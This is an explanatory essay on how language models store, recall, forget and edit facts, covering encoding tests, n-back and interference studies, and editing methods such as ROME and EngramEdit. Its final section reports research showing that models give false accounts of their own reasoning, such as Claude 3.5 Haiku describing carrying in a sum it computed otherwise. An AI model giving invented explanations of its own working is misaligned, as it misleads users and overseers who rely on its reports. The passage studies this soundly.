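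The "all" condition makes this problem look larger than it would to a user. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83 percent of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74 percent, but all four for only about 65 percent. For 40 to 50 percent of the facts that counted as unknown without thinking, the larger models failed only the reverse questions, so they could still recall those facts when asked directly.

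In Calderon and colleagues' figures for the Gemma models, the larger models stored more facts and also recalled a larger share of them. Direct recall rose from 6 percent of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47 percent in the largest. These figures suggest that access improved with size, although Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model bigger increases what it stores without necessarily improving what it can access. Recall failures did rise with size, from 13 percent of all facts in the smallest model to about 32 percent in the largest, but the smallest model had encoded few facts that it could fail to recall.

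The article text in the encoding test is a much richer cue than a category name, so a model might deduce the answer from it. Calderon and colleagues chose objects that the text shouldn't give away, and Gemma 3 1B passed the test for only 14 percent of facts, so most answers can't be obvious from the text. But a stronger model also guesses better, and unlike Tulving and Pearlstone, they didn't estimate how many correct answers were guesses.

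### Rare facts and reversed questions

Obscure facts were harder to recall than to store. The researchers compared facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the obscure facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63 percent of the obscure ones and 85 percent of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors about obscure facts to a lack of capacity to store them. That explanation still seems right for small models such as Gemma 3 4B, where the gap in encoding was much larger.

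Calderon and colleagues think a model's recall of a fact still depends on the conditions in which the fact appeared during training. Psychologists have a similar idea about people, called the encoding-specificity principle. According to *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*, a cue works only to the extent that the stored memory contains the same information, so how a person learned something determines which cues will help them recall it.

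The principle fits the results for reverse questions, but not those for wording. Half of the questions used phrases from the Wikipedia article and half were conversational. If recall depended on closely matching the training text, the questions with Wikipedia phrases should have been easier. In 104 statistical comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who corrected many errors by rewording the question. A model can answer a particular question correctly in one wording and fail in another, even if neither style of wording is easier on average.

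In 2024, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer a question that started from B. They called this the "reversal curse". One explanation is that training on "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" creates a link from the band to the club but not from the club to the band.

Calderon and colleagues dispute this, because the difficulty disappeared when they made the questions multiple-choice. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the rest did about equally well on both. The researchers infer that the models had the association in both directions but couldn't recall it in one.

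That inference is doubtful, for much the same reason that Tulving and Pearlstone distrusted recognition tests. A model given four bands to choose from could recall the club where each one first played and pick the band that started at the Boardwalk, which requires only a one-way link from band to club. The result does show that the fact is in the weights, which is what matters for deciding whether to add training data.

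Some researchers use the term "hidden knowledge" for facts that they can detect in a model's internal activity but that the model leaves out of its answers. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that a suitable context may bring out many of these facts, which would let a user reach them without access to the model's internals. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring internal activity and trying different contexts on the same facts.

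### Thinking, and the tip of the tongue

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but didn't recall directly, compared with less than 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. With it, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

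The size of the effect is surprising, because the questions need no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **More varied answers.** Thinking might make the eight answers differ more, so that at least one is right by luck.
- **Inference.** The model might work the answer out. Oasis formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that put on new bands, so the first gig was probably there.
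- **Better recall.** The text that the model writes while thinking might act as a cue for the stored fact, like a category name that the student supplies for herself.

More variety would raise the chance that at least one of eight answers is right, but it couldn't make all eight right more often. The models trained to think became more consistent, which rules out variety as the main explanation for their gains. The larger Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent, so variety may explain theirs. It is harder to rule out that the models inferred the facts instead of recalling them. Their poor recovery of facts they hadn't encoded favours better recall as the explanation, but as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which to infer it.

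Calderon and colleagues compare these recoveries to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is confident of knowing a word but can't produce it. People often get out of this state by thinking of related things, so the comparison fits the recovery, but it leaves out the confidence. Koriat (1995) describes how people who can't recall a name can be convinced that they know it and would recall it with enough time and effort. Calderon and colleagues didn't look for anything like this conviction in the models. A model that fails a question usually gives a wrong answer, and one that confidently names the wrong band differs from a person who knows they haven't yet recalled the right name.

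They also liken the multiple-choice results to the feeling of knowing, in which people predict that they would recognise an answer they can't recall. The models recognised answers, but here too nobody asked them beforehand to predict whether they would.

A signal of this kind would help software decide when to let the model think. That would be useful because thinking takes computation, and between 10 and 20 percent of facts were accessible to the strongest models only with thinking. Koriat (1993) argues that people's feeling of knowing comes from the attempt to retrieve a word, not from a monitor with direct access to memory. Relevant fragments come to mind, some of them wrong, and the feeling depends on how accessible they are. Researchers could similarly test whether fragments in a model's failed answers, such as the right city or the right decade, predict which facts thinking will recover.

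### Can answers show what a model stores?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge. In Calderon and colleagues' results, a correct continuation of the Oasis article is good evidence that the weights hold the fact, unless the model guessed it, but a failed continuation is weak evidence that they don't. Guesses aside, the number of encoding failures is therefore an upper limit on the number of facts a model lacks. The claim that the strongest models store nearly all of these facts is better supported because it rests on correct continuations.

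Calderon and colleagues relied on answers because they couldn't inspect the weights of the strongest models, and they regard it as an open question whether existing methods can reliably read facts from a network's internals. Their approach could help diagnose the Karpathy error. If Claude 3.5 Haiku could complete a passage about one of Karpathy's papers with its title, a missing fact would no longer be a good explanation.

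Model size explains much of the difference between their result and Kim and colleagues' finding that 36 percent of errors survived every rewording when the instructions demanded an answer. Calderon and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B, one of the two small models in Kim and colleagues' study. When the models answered without thinking, facts they hadn't encoded made up nearly half of Gemma's failures, compared with about an eighth of GPT-5's.

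The encoding test also gives the model more help, because it alone supplies a long passage about the subject. An error could therefore persist across thirty paraphrases and be labeled "confabulation" even though the model would produce the right answer in the middle of a Wikipedia article. So the label doesn't show that more training data would fix the error, especially for a large model.

### Working memory and the n-back test

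A model can also fail to use the text in its context window, which Anthropic's glossary likens to working memory. Human working memory holds only a few items while a person uses them. Psychologists measure it with tests such as digit span, in which people repeat longer and longer strings of digits, sometimes in reverse order. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) uses this test and another called n-back on models.

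In an n-back test, letters appear one at a time, and the participant decides whether each matches the letter n positions earlier. In a 2-back test on the sequence k, t, k, the second k is a match. The participant has to keep updating a short list of recent letters, and people do much worse as n grows.

Dongyu Gong and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 also did much worse as n rose from 1 to 3, and concluded that it had a working-memory capacity of about three items, similar to people's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that the model had lost track of the instructions. They gave GPT-3.5 and several open models the same sequences and had each model write out the letter it was comparing with the current one, which showed what task it was actually performing.

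The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter 9 percent of the time on the 2-back test, because it nearly always named the letter one position back. An examiner who saw a person do this would conclude that the person had misunderstood the task. Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, started with the correct task and drifted to 1-back about halfway through. Its own errors seemed to cause the drift, since it became more likely to give 1-back responses when Hu and Lewis filled its earlier answers with them. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99 percent of the time at 2-back and, with practice sequences of increasing difficulty, 72 percent of the time at 10-back.

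These results undermine the claim that GPT-3.5 can hold only about three letters. But Llama 3.1 70B also got worse as n rose, so performance can decline even when a model understands the task. Gong (2026) returned to the question in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, testing 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. This time the prompt showed the correct answers for all earlier letters, so errors couldn't accumulate.

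Gong measured performance by a standard quantity from psychology,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true matches that the model reports as matches, F is the share of non-matches that it wrongly reports as matches, and z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If H is 80 percent and F is 20 percent, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A model that responds "match" equally often in both cases scores 0, however often that is.

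The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Gong then checked which task best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting task was the wrong one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or higher. Misunderstanding the task therefore can't explain most of the decline.

A shortage of storage can't explain it either, because every letter stays in the context window. The errors suggest that the models confuse the target with its neighbours, a mistake people also make. At 2-back, the models wrongly reported a match for 79 percent of "lures", letters that match a neighbour of the target instead of the target itself, but for only 4 percent of other non-matches.

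Gong tested whether the attention heads that carry out the task fail to distinguish the target from its neighbours, or whether they find the target but information about other letters interferes with the decision. When the models missed a true match at 2-back, these heads favoured the wrong position only 16 percent of the time. On lures, the heads did attend to the wrong letter, but the models' internal activity still contained the information needed to reject it. A probe of that activity separated true matches from lures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 at 2-back, while the models' own answers scored 0.63.

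Interventions added strong evidence that interference from other letters causes many of the errors. Making the main heads focus more sharply raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter stood at each non-target position raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. With this change, Qwen2.5-14B did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back. The change isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter has to tell the software which letter is the target.

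Hu and Lewis were therefore right that a low n-back score doesn't reveal a model's capacity, and Gong's later work explains why models that understand the task still get worse. The answer format probably matters too, and performance may depend partly on how much a model can write down. Hu and Lewis's models wrote out the earlier letter before judging whether it matched, which left two visible letters to compare, whereas Gong's had to answer immediately.

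### When old information gets in the way

Interference also affects the more practical task of finding the latest value in a record. For example, a patient's record might list a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier information, such as the 120 and the 128, disrupts recall of a newer item, such as the 125.

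Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 such items and asked for the last value of each. The models ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to the leading systems of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. As the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of that number:

accuracy ≈ a − b ln(updates)

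Here a and b are constants that differ between models. On such a line, accuracy falls by as many percentage points between 4 and 8 updates as between 200 and 400. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. Most medium-sized models ended at zero accuracy, while the largest still did relatively well at 400 updates.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun kept the length constant in one version of the test. Accuracy still fell as interference rose. Larger models resisted interference better, but the advertised size of a model's context window made no significant difference. Having the model describe the task before answering didn't change the trend, so misunderstanding the task is again an unlikely cause. Telling the model to disregard the earlier values helped only slightly.

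People also suffer from proactive interference, but in earlier experiments their recall levelled off after a certain amount. Wang and Sun suggest that people can detach an outdated value from its label and that models can't. But the order of the updates also matters. When they arrived in strict sequence instead of randomly mixed, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some threshold and then collapsed. Gong's experiments suggest a mechanism for the errors, but they tested it only on letters.

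### Two kinds of forgetting

Users often complain that a chatbot has forgotten something they told it. Sometimes the text is gone because the conversation outgrew the context window and the software dropped or summarised the oldest part. Putting the text back solves that problem. In Wang and Sun's test, all the text is still in the context, but outdated values interfere with recall of the current one. "Forgetting" is then close to the opposite of what went wrong. Repeating the information could make the interference worse, so deleting the outdated values would be a better remedy.

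The position of text in the prompt can also matter. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that the models of the time used a relevant passage best when it was at the beginning or end of a long prompt, and worst when it was in the middle. Position can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Sun asked only for the most recent values, most of which were near the end. *Learning to Forget* (2026) likewise attributes failures well inside the context window to both the amount of competing information and distance. It proposes a remedy modelled on how sleep consolidates memories.

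Forgetting in the weights happens during training. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then taught it to add two. The second round of training quickly destroyed what the network had learned in the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use the same weights, so changing them for the new task can make the network worse at the old one. A long conversation doesn't cause this kind of forgetting because it doesn't change the weights.

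Later training may also make older facts harder for a large language model to recall, without erasing them. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model became more likely to give false answers as it learned new facts in post-training. Calderon and colleagues cite that study and a 2026 study by Kaplan and colleagues to suggest that learning new facts may interfere with a model's use of what it learned in pretraining.

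Users cannot tell an erased fact from an inaccessible one. Developers often could, by running Calderon and colleagues' encoding test before and after the later training. If the updated model no longer answers questions about the Boardwalk but still completes the article about Oasis correctly, the training has not erased the fact. Teaching it again would then be less useful than finding out what made it harder to recall.

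## Memory as a place: attempts to find and edit stored facts

Calderon and colleagues' encoding test can show that a model has encoded a fact, but not where in the weights it is. Other researchers have looked for the location. If each fact had its own place, a developer could correct an outdated answer by changing a few weights instead of retraining the network. The idea of memory as items kept at addresses led to editing methods that researchers still use, although later experiments undermined the idea.

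### Keys and values

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading them as memories. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward network computes

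FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers representing the text so far. Each row of K is a "key", and multiplying x by the keys measures how well x matches each key. The function f sets negative matches to zero, giving one coefficient per key. Each row of V is a "value", and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

Suppose x is (1, 1), the network has three memories, and each value is a list of scores for three possible next words:

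| Memory | Key | Coefficient | "Paris" | "Rome" | "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | | | 3 | 3 | 4 |

"London" scores highest in the output, although it doesn't score highest in any single memory. If x were (1, 0), only the first memory would be active and "Paris" would score highest. The network would then work like a lookup, with a key that finds the entry and a value that supplies the answer.

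Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer. For each of 160 keys, they collected the 25 training passages that matched it best. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers often responded to a particular last word, such as "press", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

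But the model rarely looked up a single entry. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's memories. In every layer, the output's top word differed from the top word of every individual memory at least 68 percent of the time, as "London" does in the table. When the output's top word did match a memory's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of".

The key-value description also isn't specific to facts. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), any linear layer trained by the standard method can be rewritten as a key-value system built from its training examples. Being able to describe a network this way is therefore weak evidence about how it stores facts. The description is still useful for interpreting what a network responds to, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it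 favourably with the method Ferrando and colleagues used to find their features.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the memories behind particular facts. They used BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". A neuron here is the part of the network that computes one key's coefficient. They scored each neuron by

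Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activity and P is the probability of the right answer. The integral adds up the changes in P as the neuron's activity rises from zero to normal. For a single neuron, the result is simply P(w̄) − P(0). If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.50 with the neuron switched off, the neuron scores 0.10.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31 percent. The drop follows largely from how they chose the neurons, since the score measures the effect of switching one off.

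Editing was a better test of whether the chosen neurons store a fact. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" altered the values attached to these neurons by subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding a multiple of the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice 34 percent of the time, while altering random neurons never had this effect. The chosen neurons clearly affect the answer, but if the fact were stored there, overwriting them should have worked more often.

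### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find which internal activity a factual answer depends on. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the software records the activity at every layer and position.
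2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, the software adds the same noise but copies the clean activity back at one layer and position.

The indirect effect of that activity is

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to almost zero, and restoring one state brought it back to 0.40, that state would have an indirect effect of about 0.40.

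Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward networks' contributions at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact, so even their account did not tie a fact to a particular layer.

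### Writing a new fact into the weights

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes one matrix in one feed-forward network. They treated the matrix, W, as a linear associative memory, an idea that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each published in 1972. Multiplying W by a key vector gives the associated value vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

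1. It finds the key, k\*, by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the input to W at the last token.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the network's normal output at that token. The search penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k\* produces v\*, with as little disturbance to other associations as possible.

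The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes how keys usually overlap, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row.

A tiny example shows what this does to other associations. Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each, that W returns every key unchanged, and that C can be ignored. To make the key (1, 0) produce (0, 1), the formula changes W as follows:

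| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W before the edit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| W after the edit | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The key (0, 1), which has no overlap with the edited key, still produces (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8) used to produce (0.6, 0.8) and now produces (0, 1.4), because its overlap with the edited key passes on 60 percent of the change. In this kind of memory, each association is spread over the matrix rather than stored in a separate slot, and each number in the matrix contributes to many associations.

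Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false statements, such as one that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one after nearly every edit, and for 96 percent of rewordings. For similar subjects that should have kept the original answer, that answer was more probable 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. The edits worked in only one direction, so reversing the statement required a second edit. The edited model also produced new falsehoods consistent with the edit, including a claim that Curie invented the first vaccine.

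### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, in the same middle layers that tracing had picked out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

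rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 would score 0.75. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in this score, and the tracing results alone explained 1.6 percent. Combining them explained only 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects.

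ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. That is a reason for caution, but they got similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, tasks in which the location of the original fact ought to matter more. Tracing never explained more than about an additional 3 percent of the variation.

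They suggest that tracing finds where information is present as the model works towards an answer, while editing finds where a change can override that answer. Since information builds up from layer to layer, a strong change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. Facts may still have locations, but an edit that works in a given layer is no longer good evidence that the fact was stored there.

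### Editing grammar with the same tools

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, asked whether these methods find anything peculiar to facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words less probable, including "both" and "several", as well as "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. The grammar neurons were about as few as the neurons for facts and were in the same layers. Yet switching them off reversed the model's choice between a right and a wrong form at most 5.2 percent of the time.

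ROME could edit grammar too. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", but the model still used "are" when the sentence was about pilots. Edits to facts were just as narrow. After they changed the model's answer for who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, it still gave a dentist for "tooth pain". After they changed its answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

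In "What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?", Jingcheng Niu and colleagues call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and say that the weights hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge. They hope that future work will be free of "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning".

The toothache example is stronger evidence against the storage picture than the grammar results or the failure with Rome. If the edited location held the fact itself, changing it should change the answer for any synonym of the subject. ROME computes its key from the words that name the subject, and the edit seems to have applied only to those words. The grammar results alone don't refute the storage picture, since a model's grammar also has to come from its weights. The failure with Rome isn't decisive because unedited models often fail reversed questions about facts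 they have.

### Where editing stands in 2025 and 2026

Later methods handle more edits at once. MEMIT, ROME's successor, can insert thousands of facts by spreading the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that don't affect a sample of other facts. Editing guided by causal tracing is still a mainstream approach, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026). *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes stored facts as "distributed but partially localizable", which is more modest than Dai and colleagues' initial claim.

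These methods do well on the usual tests, which check whether the new answer appears and survives rewording, and whether other answers stay the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added a simple negation. They changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, for example, and then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The answer should no longer be "English". With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, the model gave the edited answer this often:

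| Test set | After "is" | After "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98% | 69% |
| ZsRE | 96% | 87% |
| MQuAKE | 97% | 60% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 78% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four test sets, but the last row doesn't support this. The other rows are also hard to interpret without results from an unedited model, which might often complete "is not" with the familiar answer too. Their second test is more convincing. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B produced the new answer for 93 percent of CounterFact questions but judged the corresponding true-or-false statements correctly only 37 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that editing creates a shortcut from the subject's name to the target word, much as an attacker can find a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it.

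Edits also often fail to carry over to implied facts. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about the city where he studied should also change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite 2023 tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing methods succeeded on about 90 percent of rewordings but only about 50 percent of implications like this one. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that updates carry over better when the model learns them through a background story than as isolated facts. A story connects the new fact to others, and those connections would be unnecessary if updating a fact only meant replacing one item.

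Some updates also alter facts they were not meant to change. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) checks for this damage among all the facts a model previously answered correctly, not just those obviously related to the update. Tests limited to related facts would miss much of the damage.

Researchers can also undo edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the distinctive form of ROME's added term to identify which layer was edited, and *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reverses chosen edits while keeping the rest. If someone can recover the old answer from the edited weights, the edit must have hidden it instead of replacing it, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on an edit to remove private information.

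### Models with real addresses

Some recent models do have a memory with addresses, because their developers built one in. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced DeepSeek's Engram design, which adds a large table of vectors that the model looks up by the last few tokens of the text. In the largest version, the table holds 18.5 billion of the model's 39.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use similar tables. Switching off Engram's table harms factual recall much more than it harms the ability to use information in the prompt.

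Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, updated facts by changing only such a table, in a model called LongCat-Flash-Lite. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, they compared the result with MoEEdit, which edits the network's ordinary weights:

| | Edited prompts | New wordings | Similar subjects left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
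| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

When Cai and colleagues temporarily restored the original entries for a given fact, the edit mostly stopped working. Restoring the same number of other entries made no difference. This is much stronger evidence that a fact has a location than tracing provided for ordinary transformers.

But each address belongs to a string of words rather than to a fact. The entry for "of Alex" is active in any sentence containing that phrase, whether the sentence is about Alex's employer or birthday. Different wordings of the same fact may also use different entries. EngramEdit therefore generates several wordings of each fact, updates all of their entries together, and restricts how much it changes entries that other text uses often. In the test, about 2 percent of new wordings used none of the entries updated for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures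 on new wordings.

The same design helps explain how the model handled questions that combined several edited facts. It answered them nearly three times as accurately as with the best rival method when it reasoned step by step, but did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning when it had to answer at once. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out an intermediate step supplies the words the model uses to look up the next updated fact.

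### What each picture suggests testing

Picturing a model's memory as storage suggests finding the place that holds a fact, changing it, and checking that the model's answer changes while everything else stays the same. Causal tracing and the standard editing tests follow this plan.

If memory is distributed, as in Kohonen's and Anderson's models, facts share weights, and editing one will affect others according to how much their keys overlap. It is therefore useful to measure the overlap before an edit and predict the damage. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) does this, using the entanglement of internal representations to predict the side effects of edits.

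In a reconstructive view of memory, such as Hinton's, the model also builds each answer afresh from many associations. This view gives researchers reason to test whether an edited fact affects whole paragraphs, implied answers and true-or-false judgements, and to follow the whole process that produces an answer, including attention, as Niu and colleagues urge.

For ordinary transformers, the evidence fits a distributed memory in which some regions matter more than others for certain tasks. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), a proof-of-concept study, found that factual recall depended on particular layers, while reasoning by association was spread more widely. Facts may seem concentrated partly because of what researchers choose to test. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research uses simple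 facts with a subject, a relation and an object because they are the easiest to edit and score.

### A useful tool from a doubtful picture

ROME is still useful for editing. An edit requires a layer that responds to the subject's name and where a change can affect the answer. That layer need not have stored the original fact, which is why Hase and colleagues could edit successfully almost anywhere. Researchers now often use ROME without first tracing where a fact is stored. *CounterMoral*, a 2026 study that edits models' moral judgements, for example, applies it at a software package's default layer. EngramEdit applies ROME's basic procedure to a kind of memory that Meng and colleagues never studied. It finds an internal state that yields the new answer, then solves for the weights that produce that state.

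The storage metaphor did more harm by shaping how people judged whether an edit had worked. Someone who thinks of editing as replacing an item at an address will check that the address returns the new item, and ROME passed that test almost perfectly. The metaphor gives them no reason to check whether the model would also say "English" after "is not", or whether it would still place a Harvard student in Dublin.

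## When models give false accounts of their own reasoning

Models also make false statements about themselves. If a user asks a chatbot why it credited a paper to the wrong author, the chatbot will usually give a reason, which may be no more accurate than the original answer. People do something similar when they invent reasons for their own behaviour and believe them. Psychologists call this confabulation too. It needn't involve memory loss, so it fits Hirstein's epistemic concept better than his mnemonic one.

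### Invented reasons in people

Striking cases come from split-brain patients, whose hemispheres can no longer share information directly. Usually only the left hemisphere can speak. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then pointed to matching pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow. In a similar test, recounted in *A little history goes a long way*, a patient stood up because researchers had shown the words "stand up" to his right hemisphere, but he explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

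Healthy people also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices and explain them by naming a plausible cause. Sometimes the plausible cause is the real one, so a person can give a correct explanation without any special insight.

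Experiments on "choice blindness" go further by getting people to justify choices they didn't make. In the first of these, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported the switch in only 13 percent of these trials. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* points out that some of their reasons cited features that only the face they hadn't chosen had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that researchers found no significant difference in certainty, emotion or detail between reasons for real choices and reasons for switched ones.

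These experiments are convincing because the researchers set up the real cause of the behaviour and could compare it with the reason people gave. Testing whether a model's explanation is true requires the same kind of comparison.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues had such a check for a simple sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Their tracing found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used a memorised table of last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produced 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

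When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model's output described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The last-digit route also uses the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carrying step. They may have missed one, because their tracing captures only part of what the model does, but the two routes they found make carrying unnecessary.

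Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but learned to do sums by a separate process, in which training shaped its weights directly. On this account, nothing would make the explanation match the method. Like the shoppers, the model gave the explanation most people would suggest if asked.

### Real working and invented working

A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked through in writing. In the third, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4.

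| Problem | Written working | What the tracing found |
|---|---|---|
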